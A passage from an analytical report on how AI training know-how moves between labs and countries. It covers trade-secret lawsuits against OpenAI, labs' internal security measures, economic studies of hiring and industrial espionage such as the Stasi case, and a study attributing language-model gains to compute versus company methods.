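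xAI's early success against Li also weakened its case against OpenAI. Because the restraining order kept him from starting work, there was no reason to think that OpenAI had used anything he took. Blocking the leak was surely worth more to xAI than a stronger lawsuit, but a lab that stops a leak in time may be unable to make the rival pay for it.

### Why it is hard to prove that a lab used a secret

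Even if the appeal succeeds, xAI will have to show that its secrets ended up in OpenAI's systems. In older industries, copying is often evident from the product. Beck Reed Riden describes a case in which a competitor's design software had the same odd bugs as Autodesk's, which suggested that someone had copied the code.

The closest precedent for AI is a 2019 case about self-driving cars. WeRide accused two former managers of taking its source code to a new firm, AllRide. WeRide could not inspect AllRide's code, so its expert relied on what could be observed from outside. Ten weeks after one of the managers left, AllRide demonstrated driving skills that the expert thought nobody could have developed independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, the only position that worked with WeRide's code. WeRide put its radar there too, but most competitors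 did not. This evidence was enough for the court to grant a preliminary injunction, which restrains a defendant until the trial.

Inferring theft from how quickly a company catches up would be much less reliable for language models. Two Chinese companies released reasoning models within 11 weeks of OpenAI's o1-preview, and no public evidence suggests that either had stolen OpenAI's method. A court that treated fast imitation as a sign of theft would wrongly implicate many companies that had only read the announcement and worked hard.

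The firm also argues that AI is a special case because even the developers do not understand how their models work, and it quotes Sam Altman and Dario Amodei admitting this.

Plaintiffs probably struggle to prove that a lab used a stolen recipe mainly because they can't see the lab's files. An expert could search its training code, data lists and experiment records for the recipe without understanding the model's weights. But a court grants access to those files only after the plaintiff has made a plausible case, and xAI never got that far.

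If an employee remembered a secret from a previous job, even full access to the new lab's records might not help prove that the lab used it. The records would show a new setting, a few short trials and a good result, as they might if the lab had found the setting independently.

### Apple against OpenAI

The other large dispute of 2026 concerns consumer devices, not model training. In July Apple sued OpenAI, io Products (a hardware start-up OpenAI bought in 2025) and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan and Chang Liu. Tan spent 24 years at Apple and is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and Liu is on OpenAI's technical staff. According to Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets*, the alleged aim was to speed up OpenAI's move into consumer hardware. In August Apple alleged that at least 11 more people had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI, according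 to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI, Tan and Liu deny the original allegations and say Apple's case depends on unauthorised monitoring of Liu's personal messages after he left Apple.

Apple has got further than xAI did. In October the judge told OpenAI to hand over some documents quickly and called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken", as Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reported. He also said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets it seemingly admits* (2026). OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed material and to have specialists copy the contents of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026). Apple now says the court has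 ordered OpenAI to stop using its information. Neither the agreement nor such an order is a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) gives the trial date as 19 July 2027.

OpenAI filed counterclaims on 27 November, accusing Apple of obtaining its secrets by rehiring a man who had seen details of a new device and the plans for later ones during six months at OpenAI. It also accuses Apple of discouraging suppliers from working with OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026) reports that Apple denied both charges. In October, when OpenAI first complained about the rehired man, Apple said its own investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information.

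OpenAI also says in its filing that 400 people have left Apple to join it. Apple has accused Tan, Liu and at least 11 others, which would be about 3% of the 400. The share who stole something could be higher, because Apple cannot search everyone's devices, or lower, because no court has confirmed any of the accusations. Either way, the number of people who moved is poor evidence that a large theft took place.

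OpenAI says former Apple employees might still have Apple's files because Apple encourages staff to work on their personal Apple devices and accounts, then makes it hard to separate private material from company material when they leave. It argues in its filing that Apple could therefore accuse "virtually any departing employee". Apple replies that the case is about deliberate theft, not files that people kept by accident. OpenAI's argument would apply to any lab whose staff read work messages on their own phones.

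### What labs do inside

Because suing after a leak works poorly, labs try to stop secrets from leaving. They also have to show some effort before they can sue, because information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has tried to protect it. xAI says in its court filings that it used background checks, security training, limits on who could see the Grok code, restrictions on sending data out and monitoring of unusual downloads. Departing employees had to sign a certificate that they had returned everything. Companies write such lists to satisfy a judge, so the lists may make their security look better than it was. If xAI's accusations are true, Li still got the entire code base out and signed the certificate a week later.

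The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, besides its "tenting" policy, had introduced fingerprint checks for some rooms, kept some technology on computers with no outside connection, and required approval for any internet connection from its systems. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights.

Limiting the speed at which data can leave a lab helps protect model weights because the files are so large. If the limit were 10 million bits a second, a thief would need more than nine days to copy a one-terabyte model, which would give security staff time to notice. A ten-kilobyte file with the settings of a training run would get out in less than a hundredth of a second. The limit therefore protects finished models much better than it protects the methods for making them.

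| Measure | Effect on hiring | Effect on talk | Effect on theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need-to-know access | Each leaver knows less | Each insider has less to tell | Fewer files within reach |
| Monitoring of downloads | None | None | Can catch bulk copying, but misses photographs of a screen |
| Limits on outgoing data | None | None | Slows theft of weights, barely hinders small files |
| Vetting of recruits | None on later departures | Little | May keep out a planted spy |
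| Exit certificates | Remind leavers of their duties | Little | Make it easier to sue |
| Non-compete clauses, where valid | Delay the move while know-how ages | None | None |

Need-to-know access is the only measure in the table that substantially restricts all three channels, but it also interferes with everyday research more than any of the others.

Monitoring depends on guessing how people will copy information. Google's software missed Ding's notes because he had pasted the text into another program first. In October 2026, prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The device was inside toilet paper behind a television, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*. The charge is unproven, but a system that counts downloads would not detect a recorder.

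Vetting has a different weakness in that it happens too early. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that Google and OpenAI had tightened staff screening over fears of Chinese espionage. Ding had worked at Google for three years before his first upload, and Li had been at xAI for 17 months when he allegedly copied its code. A background check on their first day would have had to predict what they would do more than a year later.

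### What governments do

China restricts travel by people who might take its know-how abroad. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the United States might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway were told to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards. *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. China has not published the travel instructions, so it is hard to know how many people they cover.

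The limits make it harder for American labs to recruit people from DeepSeek or to question them over dinner. They must also hurt China, since a researcher who can't visit San Francisco misses the parties and conference corridors where people pick up hints about the leading labs.

The United States has no general rule against taking an AI job in China. The closest is a rule from October 2022 that requires American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips there, which forced many engineers at Chinese chip companies to stop work. Another rule treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. It can require a chip designer to get a licence before showing certain documents to a Chinese engineer, but it exempts permanent residents and published research.

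American visa policy mostly affects people at the start of their careers. Since 2020 the government has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions it links to the Chinese military. In May 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, announced that he would "aggressively" revoke the visas of Chinese students, including those in critical fields, but three months later President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students were welcome. Turning students away may keep out a few future spies, but it does little to stop an experienced engineer with a green card from taking know-how to a rival.

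### What the restrictions cost

The first drawback of secrecy within a lab is that it slows the lab's own research. A team that can't see another's failed experiments may repeat them, and experiments take most of a lab's compute. It may also miss that a fix from one project would help in another. If all this made a lab 5% slower, to use an invented figure, the lab would lose about 18 days of progress each year. Secrecy would then help it stay ahead only if it slowed followers by more than that. Nobody outside the labs has published a measurement of either effect, and it's quite possible that the labs haven't measured them themselves.

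Secrecy also makes a lab less attractive to work for, because researchers build their reputations on published work and on being free to change jobs. Candidates are likely to remember De Freitas's advice not to sign DeepMind's contracts. A lab can compensate researchers, as DeepMind does when it pays them to wait, but it then gets no work from a highly paid researcher for up to a year. Threats of legal action can also put researchers off. OpenAI, the defendant, called xAI's request for more time an attempt to "bully" former employees. Even if that description is one-sided, an engineer with an offer from a competitor would notice what happened to Li's colleagues.

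Suspicion does the most harm when it falls on a whole nationality. Between 2018 and 2022, the US Department of Justice ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage that also pursued academics over undeclared Chinese connections. Prosecutors charged one of them, the MIT engineering professor Gang Chen, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department then ended the programme and acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias.

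A lab's public statements can also drive researchers away. The Yao Shunyu who moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025 wrote on his website that Anthropic's hostile statements about China, which it had called an "adversarial nation", accounted for about 40% of his decision. He stayed in the United States, so China gained nothing, but Anthropic lost a researcher to one of its two main competitors. Nearly nine in ten of the established Chinese researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed had stayed in the United States, so a policy that drove away even a modest share of such people could easily lose more know-how than it protected.

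Some of these restrictions disrupt research more than others. Logging downloads and slowing the transfer of very large files hardly hinder honest researchers of any nationality, and they protect the things that are easiest to copy. Broad bans on access or hiring interfere with far more useful work for each secret they protect. A lab that wanted to protect its secrets with the least disruption would probably start with file controls.

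### What would still get through

Under the strictest realistic regime, every leading lab would tightly compartmentalize information, use computers without internet access and keep careful logs, and California would allow paid one-year non-compete clauses. The non-compete change is the least likely part because it would overturn a policy more than 150 years old. The labs would still be companies that sell their models, employ thousands of people and let them resign.

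Such rules would make it very hard for an ordinary employee to copy weights or a large code base. A foreign intelligence service, with more time and skill than Ding had, might still manage it. Someone could also photograph a page of settings or write it down from memory at home.

Hiring would slow but not stop. After waiting a year, a researcher would bring few current recipes but would still have good judgement about which experiments to try and remember many that had failed. No court would prevent the new employer from using that experience.

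Short pieces of information would be the hardest to contain. Someone could say "use a smaller model and much more text" to a friend in a few seconds. Compartments would reduce the number of people who knew this, but they couldn't stop those people from talking privately, and the teams that trained and ran a new model would still need to know its main features.

The rules would not restrict papers, open weights or distillation. A lab would also still have to release its models to earn money, and followers would learn from each release, as they did from o1, which direction was worth their compute.

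## Measured effects of hiring and spying on those who did it

Economists and historians have tried to measure what organisations gained by hiring a competitor's staff or stealing its secrets. Most of their evidence comes from older industries, such as semiconductors and chemicals, where engineers file patents and governments keep statistics.

### Engineers who changed employer

Patents cite earlier patents that they build on or resemble. If a company hires an engineer and its patents then cite the old employer's patents more often, some knowledge probably moved with the engineer. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, Almeida and Kogut (1999) applied this idea to important semiconductor inventions. They compared the locations of patents that cited these inventions with those of similar patents that did not. In a few regions, above all Silicon Valley,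 the citing patents were unusually likely to come from near the original inventors. They also traced the careers of major patent holders and found that engineers' moves between local companies helped to explain the pattern.

Almeida's thesis, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, found that chip design knowledge spread locally but manufacturing knowledge did not. A likely reason is that a design idea makes sense anywhere, while a manufacturing process depends on one factory's machines.

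In *Learning-by-Hiring* (2003), Song, Almeida and Wu studied engineers who left American companies for foreign ones. The new employer was more likely to draw on the old employer's patents if it relied less on its own past technology, if the engineer's expertise was far from its own, and if the engineer worked outside its main field. Moves across borders transferred knowledge about as well as moves within a country. By this reasoning, Meta had more to learn from OpenAI's staff about reasoning models, which it lacked, than about pre-training, which it had done for years.

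These studies do not show whether the new colleagues learned anything from the recruits. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) tested this by comparing how often a company cited an inventor's earlier patents before and after hiring the inventor. Citations rose by 219% on average, but almost half of the increase came from the recruits citing their own work, and that share stayed high for years. A company that loses such a recruit therefore loses much of the knowledge it hired them for.

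Citations are also a poor measure of who learned what. Alcácer, Gittelman and Sampat (2009) found that US patent examiners added 63% of the citations on the average patent, and every citation on 40% of patents. When an examiner adds a citation, the inventor may never have seen the earlier patent. Patents also leave out whatever a company keeps secret. AI labs rarely patent a training recipe or a data mix, so a citation study of OpenAI and its rivals would miss most of the know-how that matters to them.

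### Non-compete clauses and innovation

Changes in the law allow a better test, because they affect many companies that did not ask for them. Michigan refused to enforce non-compete clauses until 1985, when its legislators repealed the ban, apparently by accident, while rewriting the state's antitrust law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used patent records to follow inventors there and in states that still refused to enforce the clauses. Inventors in Michigan became about 8% less likely to change employer, relative to the other states. The fall was larger for inventors who specialised in a narrow technical field, as many researchers at leading AI labs do.

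Less movement of staff between companies could help or harm innovation. A company may spend more on research if its staff cannot take the results to a rival, but other companies then learn less and fewer people start new ones. Johnson, Lipsitz and Pei, in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), examined every change in American state law on enforcing these agreements from 1991 to 2014. After an average-sized tightening of enforcement, patenting fell by 16% to 19% over ten years. Publicly listed companies did invest more, but the effects of fewer new companies and less movement between employers outweighed this.

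So hiring from competitors seems to benefit an industry as a whole. The leading company may still lose from it, since a clause restricting such hiring could extend its lead even while slowing everyone's research. The result also doesn't show how much a single follower gains, because it combines the companies that lost staff with those that hired them.

### What companies gain from hiring AI staff

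Two recent studies look at AI workers directly. One, *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025), used about 460 million job records, mostly from online career profiles, to trace moves among more than 16,000 American companies between 2010 and 2023. It classed about 1.2 million people as AI workers because their job titles or descriptions contained certain AI terms. It then tested whether companies that hired from places with a lot of AI expertise sold more for a given amount of staff, capital and materials.

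They measured that expertise as

AI pool = Σ *p*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the share of company *i*'s staff who work on AI, and *p*ᵢ is the share of the new employer's AI hires who came from company *i*. For example, a bank might take three-quarters of its AI hires from a company where 1% of staff work on AI, and a quarter from one where 5% do. Its pool would be 2%.

Wang and colleagues estimate an effect of about 0.5%. In their equation, doubling the pool goes with about 0.35% more sales, or $35 million for a company that sells $10 billion a year. They describe the spillover as two to three times as large as the one from ordinary IT workers, but only after adjusting for the smaller share of staff who work on AI, about 0.2% compared with 2% for IT. Without that adjustment, the effect for IT is larger, at 2% to 3% in earlier studies.

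Wang and colleagues conclude that the gains come from hiring people who worked at "flat and lean" companies, which have few layers of management and routinely run quick experiments. Once they accounted for these traits, the AI pool no longer had a clear effect. Their explanation is that such companies produce generalists who can adapt to a new employer.

The evidence for the first trait is weaker than it looks, because the study measures flatness as the number of employees divided by the number of levels, and counts at most 12 levels. A start-up with 60 staff in six levels scores 10, while a corporation with 120,000 staff in 12 levels scores 10,000. The measure therefore mostly picks out large companies. When the study included both traits at once, only flatness still had a clear effect, so the study may actually show a benefit from hiring from large employers.

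Successful companies might also find it easier to recruit from the best places. To account for this, Wang and colleagues used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete clauses, which affect whom a company can hire but should not otherwise affect its sales. The effect stayed positive and grew, but they did not consider the new sizes reliable enough to interpret.

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, scored listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022 on their position in the whole network of AI staff moves. Companies scored highly if they hired AI staff from companies that were themselves attractive to AI staff. A rise of one standard deviation in this score, a fairly ordinary difference between companies, went with a 2.3% higher enterprise value (roughly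 the price of buying the whole company, including its debts) the next year. The link with earnings was weaker and could have been due to chance.

Li and colleagues also matched 139 companies whose position had suddenly improved with similar ones whose position had not. The first group was later worth about 10% more. But they acknowledge that better prospects can attract investors and researchers at the same time. Share prices also do not show whether anyone learned anything.

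American companies were also less likely to stay popular with AI staff than with other workers. About 73% of those in the top tenth of the AI network were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers.

Neither study covers frontier labs as a group. Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company are in the data, but so are banks, shops and carmakers that use AI, and most of the "AI workers" have surely never trained a large language model. OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed companies, so their gains from hiring could not appear in the data. Li and colleagues also left out moves between their three regions, and neither study measured what Chinese companies gained. The results suggest that hiring AI staff helps ordinary companies a little, but they are almost no guide to what happens when a company that is behind in AI hires someone who helped to train Gemini.

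### What East Germany gained from spying

Spies seldom leave complete records, but a database kept by East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. It lists each item the Stasi's informants in the West supplied, with the date, the source's code name and keywords. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to estimate what East Germany gained from this spying between 1970 and 1989.

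Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to communist countries, so East Germany stole technology it could not buy. An earlier version of the study, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), reports that the Stasi's science and technology section had about 260 full-time staff by the end of 1988. Many of its informants were mid-level engineers at West German companies. One worked for the American chip company Texas Instruments.

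Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign the reports to industries. The published analysis covers 151,627 items and 16 sectors, according to the American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020). They then calculated each sector's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and capital, in both halves of Germany. In plain terms, their main equation is

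change in the West's lead = *β* × (information received ÷ the sector's output) + other influences

The other influences include research spending on both sides and how far behind the sector was at the start. *β* was negative, which means that East German sectors that received more stolen information did better against their Western counterparts. In the published results, one standard deviation more information reduced the gap by 7.3 percentage points, according to the Washington think tank ITIF.

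The Stasi might have spied most on industries that East Germany was about to expand anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore repeated the analysis using only reports from informants who were already active at the start of the period, since the Stasi could not have recruited them in response to later plans. They also used cases where an informant suddenly stopped supplying material. In the 2017 version, both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the simple analysis. They also checked whether other developed countries had gained on West Germany's productivity in the same industries, as they would have if the reports had merely happened to cover industries where West Germany was slowing down, and found that they had not.

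Glitz and Meyersson estimate that without the spying, East Germany's productivity as a share of West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if an East German factory produced 40% as much as a Western one from the same inputs (an invented figure), it would have produced 34.7% as much without stolen information. The American Economic Association describes the same result as productivity about 15% higher than it would have been without the spying, and puts the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. A few hundred officers and their informants must have cost far less than that.

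### Why a few reports mattered most

Relatively few high-quality reports produced most of the gain. This would make sense if many reports repeated what East German engineers already knew or could read in a journal, while a few described processes they had failed to work out. The number of documents stolen is therefore a poor measure of the damage, and Linwei Ding's 14,000 pages could be worth less than one page of settings.

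The gains were also larger in sectors that were already close to West Germany's level. These sectors had engineers who could understand a report and factories that could act on it. In the examples shown by the American Economic Association, East German output of polyester and of small computers rose along with the number of reports on each. (The influence could also have run the other way, since a factory preparing to make computers would have asked the Stasi for more about them.)

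In the country that did the spying, sectors that received more stolen information applied for fewer patents, which suggests that theft partly replaced their own research. "It's not a strategy to become a world leader," Meyersson told *Science*, in an article excerpted by OODA Loop. Applications may also have fallen partly because a factory could hardly patent a process it had copied from a Western company.

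Historians have been less impressed by the Stasi's results. According to Georgia Tech, where she taught, Kristie Macrakis welcomed the study for putting numbers on what she had found in the archives, but she had judged the spying ultimately a failure. She argued that high-tech espionage required secrecy while good research required openness. Early successes included a copy of IBM's 360 mainframe, but copying worked badly when East Germany tried to make a one-megabit memory chip in the 1980s. Zatlin (2008) found in *Out of Sight* that stolen samples of Toshiba and Intel chips did not narrow the country's gap in microelectronics.

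The two views can both be true if East Germany was falling behind in electronics and spying slowed its decline. It was a long way behind in 1989, so the spying plainly did not let it catch up. In the 2017 version of their study, Glitz and Meyersson nevertheless estimated that the gap would have been considerably wider without the spying.

Other communist countries may have gained less. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that the Soviet Union repeatedly struggled to use the industrial technology it stole, which often led to technical dead ends.

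### Recent thefts from American companies

No one has a comparable archive for China. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) instead collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal business secrets from American companies for foreign beneficiaries, 126 of them successful. China was the beneficiary in nearly four-fifths, and semiconductors were the most frequent target. Within five years, companies that lost secrets had about 40% less revenue and research spending than others in the same industry. Companies where the attempted theft failed had no such losses.

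That is a very large effect on the victims. Only 27 cases involved a suspected company listed on a stock exchange, too few to measure what the thieves gained, so Kao and Tadepalli used trade figures instead. Over ten years, American exports in the affected industries fell by 60%, while Chinese exports dipped and then recovered, with no net gain.

China may still have gained from the thefts. Chinese exports rose in industries where the attempted theft had failed, which suggests that something besides theft affected the figures. Export figures also leave out what Chinese companies sold at home, and the sample contains only thefts that were discovered and made public.

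The victims lost the most revenue in industries that spent relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli think this is because technology goes out of date more slowly there, so a stolen secret stays valuable for longer. By the same reasoning, a thief should get less lasting benefit from one theft in an industry that changes as fast as AI.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

The first Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of a follower using stolen knowledge to catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949.

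Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb project are fairly modest. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress put it at 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the stolen information, which implies a saving of about two or three years. In September 1951 Soviet physicists tested their own design, which was lighter than the American one and about twice as powerful. If that date shows what they could do unaided, copying the American bomb saved them two years. But they might have finished their own design sooner if Stalin's officials had not insisted on copying the proven one first.

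The saving was no larger because the Soviet Union, even with the drawings, had to make its own plutonium. It had to find and mine uranium ore and build reactors, and its first production reactor started only in June 1948. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the project, also feared the intelligence might be false, so he had scientists repeat many of the measurements. Besides, some of the essential knowledge was public. The US government published the Smyth Report, an official account of its project, days after the bombing of Hiroshima, and a Russian translation soon followed. The report confirmed which ways of producing bomb material worked.

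Britain offers a comparison because about two dozen scientists from its mission, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos, and several later helped to build Britain's own bomb. The British government decided in January 1947 to build one and tested it in October 1952, three years after the Soviet test. Britain's experienced scientists did not make up for the enormous resources that Stalin gave his project. The Soviet Union had also started earlier, so the comparison cannot show whether people or documents are worth more.

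### Liang Mong-song at Samsung and SMIC

The career of Liang Mong-song, a chip engineer, is a closer parallel to hiring in AI. He spent about 17 years at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and became one of its senior research managers. He left in 2009, taught in South Korea and officially joined Samsung, a competitor, in 2011.

TSMC sued him. It said that Samsung's manufacturing processes had become more and more like its own, citing a technical comparison that it had commissioned. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court upheld an order that barred him from working for Samsung until the end of that year and from disclosing TSMC's secrets. By then he had been there for about four years. Samsung had begun mass production of its 14-nanometre chips early in 2015, a few months before TSMC's rival 16-nanometre process reached the same stage. (A smaller number means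 a newer generation of chip.)

Many people credit Liang with Samsung's success, and he was probably important to it. But Samsung had also spent many billions of dollars on factories and done research with IBM for years. It could have improved a good deal without him, though perhaps not fast enough to overtake TSMC.

In 2017 Liang moved to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, as joint chief executive. SMIC was still struggling with 28-nanometre chips. His resignation letter of December 2020 became public, though he stayed at the company. In it he wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed everything from 28 to 7 nanometres in three years, and that other companies would have needed at least ten. He was in a dispute with the board at the time and had a strong motive to stress his achievements, but the analysis firm TechInsights later found SMIC's 7-nanometre chips in products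 on sale.

| Generation | TSMC in volume production | SMIC in production | SMIC's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015, before Liang | About 4 years |
| 16 or 14 nm | 2015 | Late 2019 | About 4 years |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 in a simple chip, 2023 in a phone | 3 to 5 years |

Judging by these dates, SMIC was about as far behind after Liang's arrival as it had been before. TSMC kept improving, so SMIC might have fallen much further behind without him. But SMIC did not catch up with his help, as Samsung arguably had. One reason is that export controls kept SMIC from buying the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC and Samsung use to print patterns on their newest chips, and an engineer's know-how could not replace those machines.

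Liang's career also shows how long general skill can last. He left TSMC years before any company mass-produced 14- or 7-nanometre chips, so he could not have remembered TSMC's finished recipes for them. Most of what he brought to SMIC must have been judgement about how to develop a new process, along with whatever he had learned at Samsung.

### What carries over to AI

The most obvious difference is how quickly stolen knowledge goes out of date. A stolen process for making polyester could stay useful for many years, while a training recipe is out of date after about one. A single theft should therefore help an AI follower for a shorter time than it helped an East German factory. But the Stasi kept informants in place for years, and an informant inside a frontier lab could pass on each new method as the lab adopted it.

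A shortage of compute limits what a follower can do with new knowledge, much as a shortage of uranium limited the Soviet Union and a lack of chip-printing machines limited SMIC. But an algorithmic secret can partly make up for missing chips, whereas a weapon design could not have halved the time needed to open a uranium mine. Algorithmic secrets may therefore help a follower short of compute more than weapon designs helped one short of plutonium.

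East Germany also had few lawful ways to get Western technology. A follower in AI can read papers, download open weights and query its rivals' models, so it can already get much of what a spy might bring. That is a good reason to expect espionage to add less to a Chinese lab's progress than it added to East German productivity. The exception is information that leading labs never publish and outsiders cannot learn from their products, such as the details of training data. If relatively few reports produced most of East Germany's gain, a few such details could matter more than everything else a follower steals.

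The Barcelona School of Economics' *The benefits of industrial espionage* suggests that the East German results remain relevant to countries with strong central governments, such as China and Russia. The comparison is rather loose for AI because East German factories followed a state plan and faced little competition at home, so they could let stolen technology replace their own research. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba compete with one another, and any that stopped experimenting would soon fall behind. MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend heavily on experiments, with no sign that copying has replaced research there.

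## How much of followers' progress these channels explain

Glitz and Meyersson found that East Germany would have fallen further behind West Germany without stolen information. Nobody has measured this effect for AI, but test scores, spending figures and the growth of compute put some limits on how much of a follower's progress can come from hiring, talk and theft.

### What it means to close a channel

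The question is how much later a follower would reach a given capability if one channel closed and everything else stayed open:

delay = date reached without the channel − date reached with it

Suppose a lab hires an engineer who knows a method worth four months of progress, and one of its researchers also hears about the method from a friend. Stopping only the hiring or only the talk would not delay the lab, because it would still learn the method through the other channel. Stopping both would delay it by four months. The two separate delays therefore add up to zero, although the two channels together account for the whole gain.

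The shares of progress credited to each channel need not add up to 100%. Suppose a method would save a lab four months but needs both a hired engineer and a large cluster of chips. Losing either one delays the lab by the full four months, so the separate delays add up to eight months, or 200% of the progress. If the lab could instead learn the method through either of two channels, losing only one would cause no delay, and the shares would add up to 0%. Saying that hiring explains a fifth of followers' progress therefore means little unless we know which other channels stay open.

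Statisticians can make the shares add up to 100% with a Shapley decomposition, which adds the channels in every possible order and averages what each one contributes. In the example with the talkative friend, hiring adds four months if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets credit for two months, and so does talk. This divides the credit fairly, but it doesn't show what the lab would lose by giving up one channel. In this example the lab would lose nothing, because the other channel would still provide all four months.

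The delay also depends on the follower. Meta had plenty of chips in 2025 but no reasoning model, so hiring could help it far more than it could help DeepSeek, most of whose known authors had worked only in China.

### What the scores of 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate compute from methods. They collected the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. The models came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted this equation:

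ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *C* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

Here *y* is a model's score, adjusted for lucky guesses. The left side converts it to log-odds, so a gain near 90% counts for more than the same gain near 50%. *C* is the compute used for training, and *β*₀ is a constant. *δ* is the same for every model from the same period, so it captures progress shared by the whole field. *ν* is the same for every model from one company and represents its "secret sauce". *ε* is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

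*β*, the increase in log-odds from ten times the compute, was estimated at 0.79, enough to raise a score of 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other effect by *β* gives the equivalent number of tenfold increases in compute. Models from the last period had log-odds 0.69 higher than models from the first with the same compute, so shared progress was worth about 7.5 times the compute (10^(0.69 / 0.79)).

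At the frontier, compute mattered far more than that. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. By the estimates Mertens and colleagues used, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute to train as Llama 2 70B.

| Source of the gain from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
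| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company effects | +0.3 |
| The individual models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. In a Shapley decomposition across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the differences in scores and company effects explain about 14%, while 47% remains unexplained.

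The frontier result depends heavily on GPT-4.5's training compute, which is uncertain. OpenAI has not published the figure, so Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate. The −1.3 in the table compares GPT-4.5 with Llama 2 70B. Llama 2 70B did better than the equation predicts from its compute, date and developer, and GPT-4.5 did somewhat worse. GPT-4.5 may have been inefficient, but overestimating its compute would produce the same result. When the researchers repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from the same outside source, compute was still the main driver.

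The 7.5-fold gain is also less certain than it looks. All of it came between the first and second periods, with none between the second and third. Among the ten major developers, the gain was only about twofold and could have been due to chance.

The company effects are the study's most relevant results on secrets, but they are hard to interpret. Compared with small developers, Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute, OpenAI about ten times, Alibaba's Qwen team seven times and DeepSeek 2.3 times. But the margins of error for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so wide that their true effects could be zero. The study therefore doesn't show whether the labs most likely to have valuable secrets actually have them.

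Mertens and colleagues say a large company effect may come from better data, good engineering or a stronger model used as a teacher, rather than from a secret method. Distillation probably accounts for much of what their equation counts as secret sauce at Microsoft and Nvidia, the companies with the two largest effects. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text written by other models. Nvidia made its Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller one on the larger one's outputs, and the compute figure for Minitron appears to cover only this training step.

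Even among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for release date. A lab that hires from a leading company may therefore get someone who worked on one of its less efficient models.

The data stop in March 2025, and the main analysis covers one test. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because nobody had figures for the compute they use while answering. With those models added, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor. On a mathematics test, shared progress was equivalent to 11 times the compute instead of 7.5, and company effects mattered more. Followers have had most to learn in reasoning and mathematics since March 2025, so the same study with current data might well attribute more progress to methods.

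Even a perfect version of the study wouldn't show how much progress followers would have made without these channels. A lab that uses 5,000 times as much compute needs people who can keep the chips busy and the training stable, but the equation counts all the resulting gain as an effect of compute. It also can't separate methods a follower copied from those it invented. A method that everyone copies counts as shared progress, while one that only a single follower copies counts as that follower's secret sauce.

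### Working with a tenth of the compute

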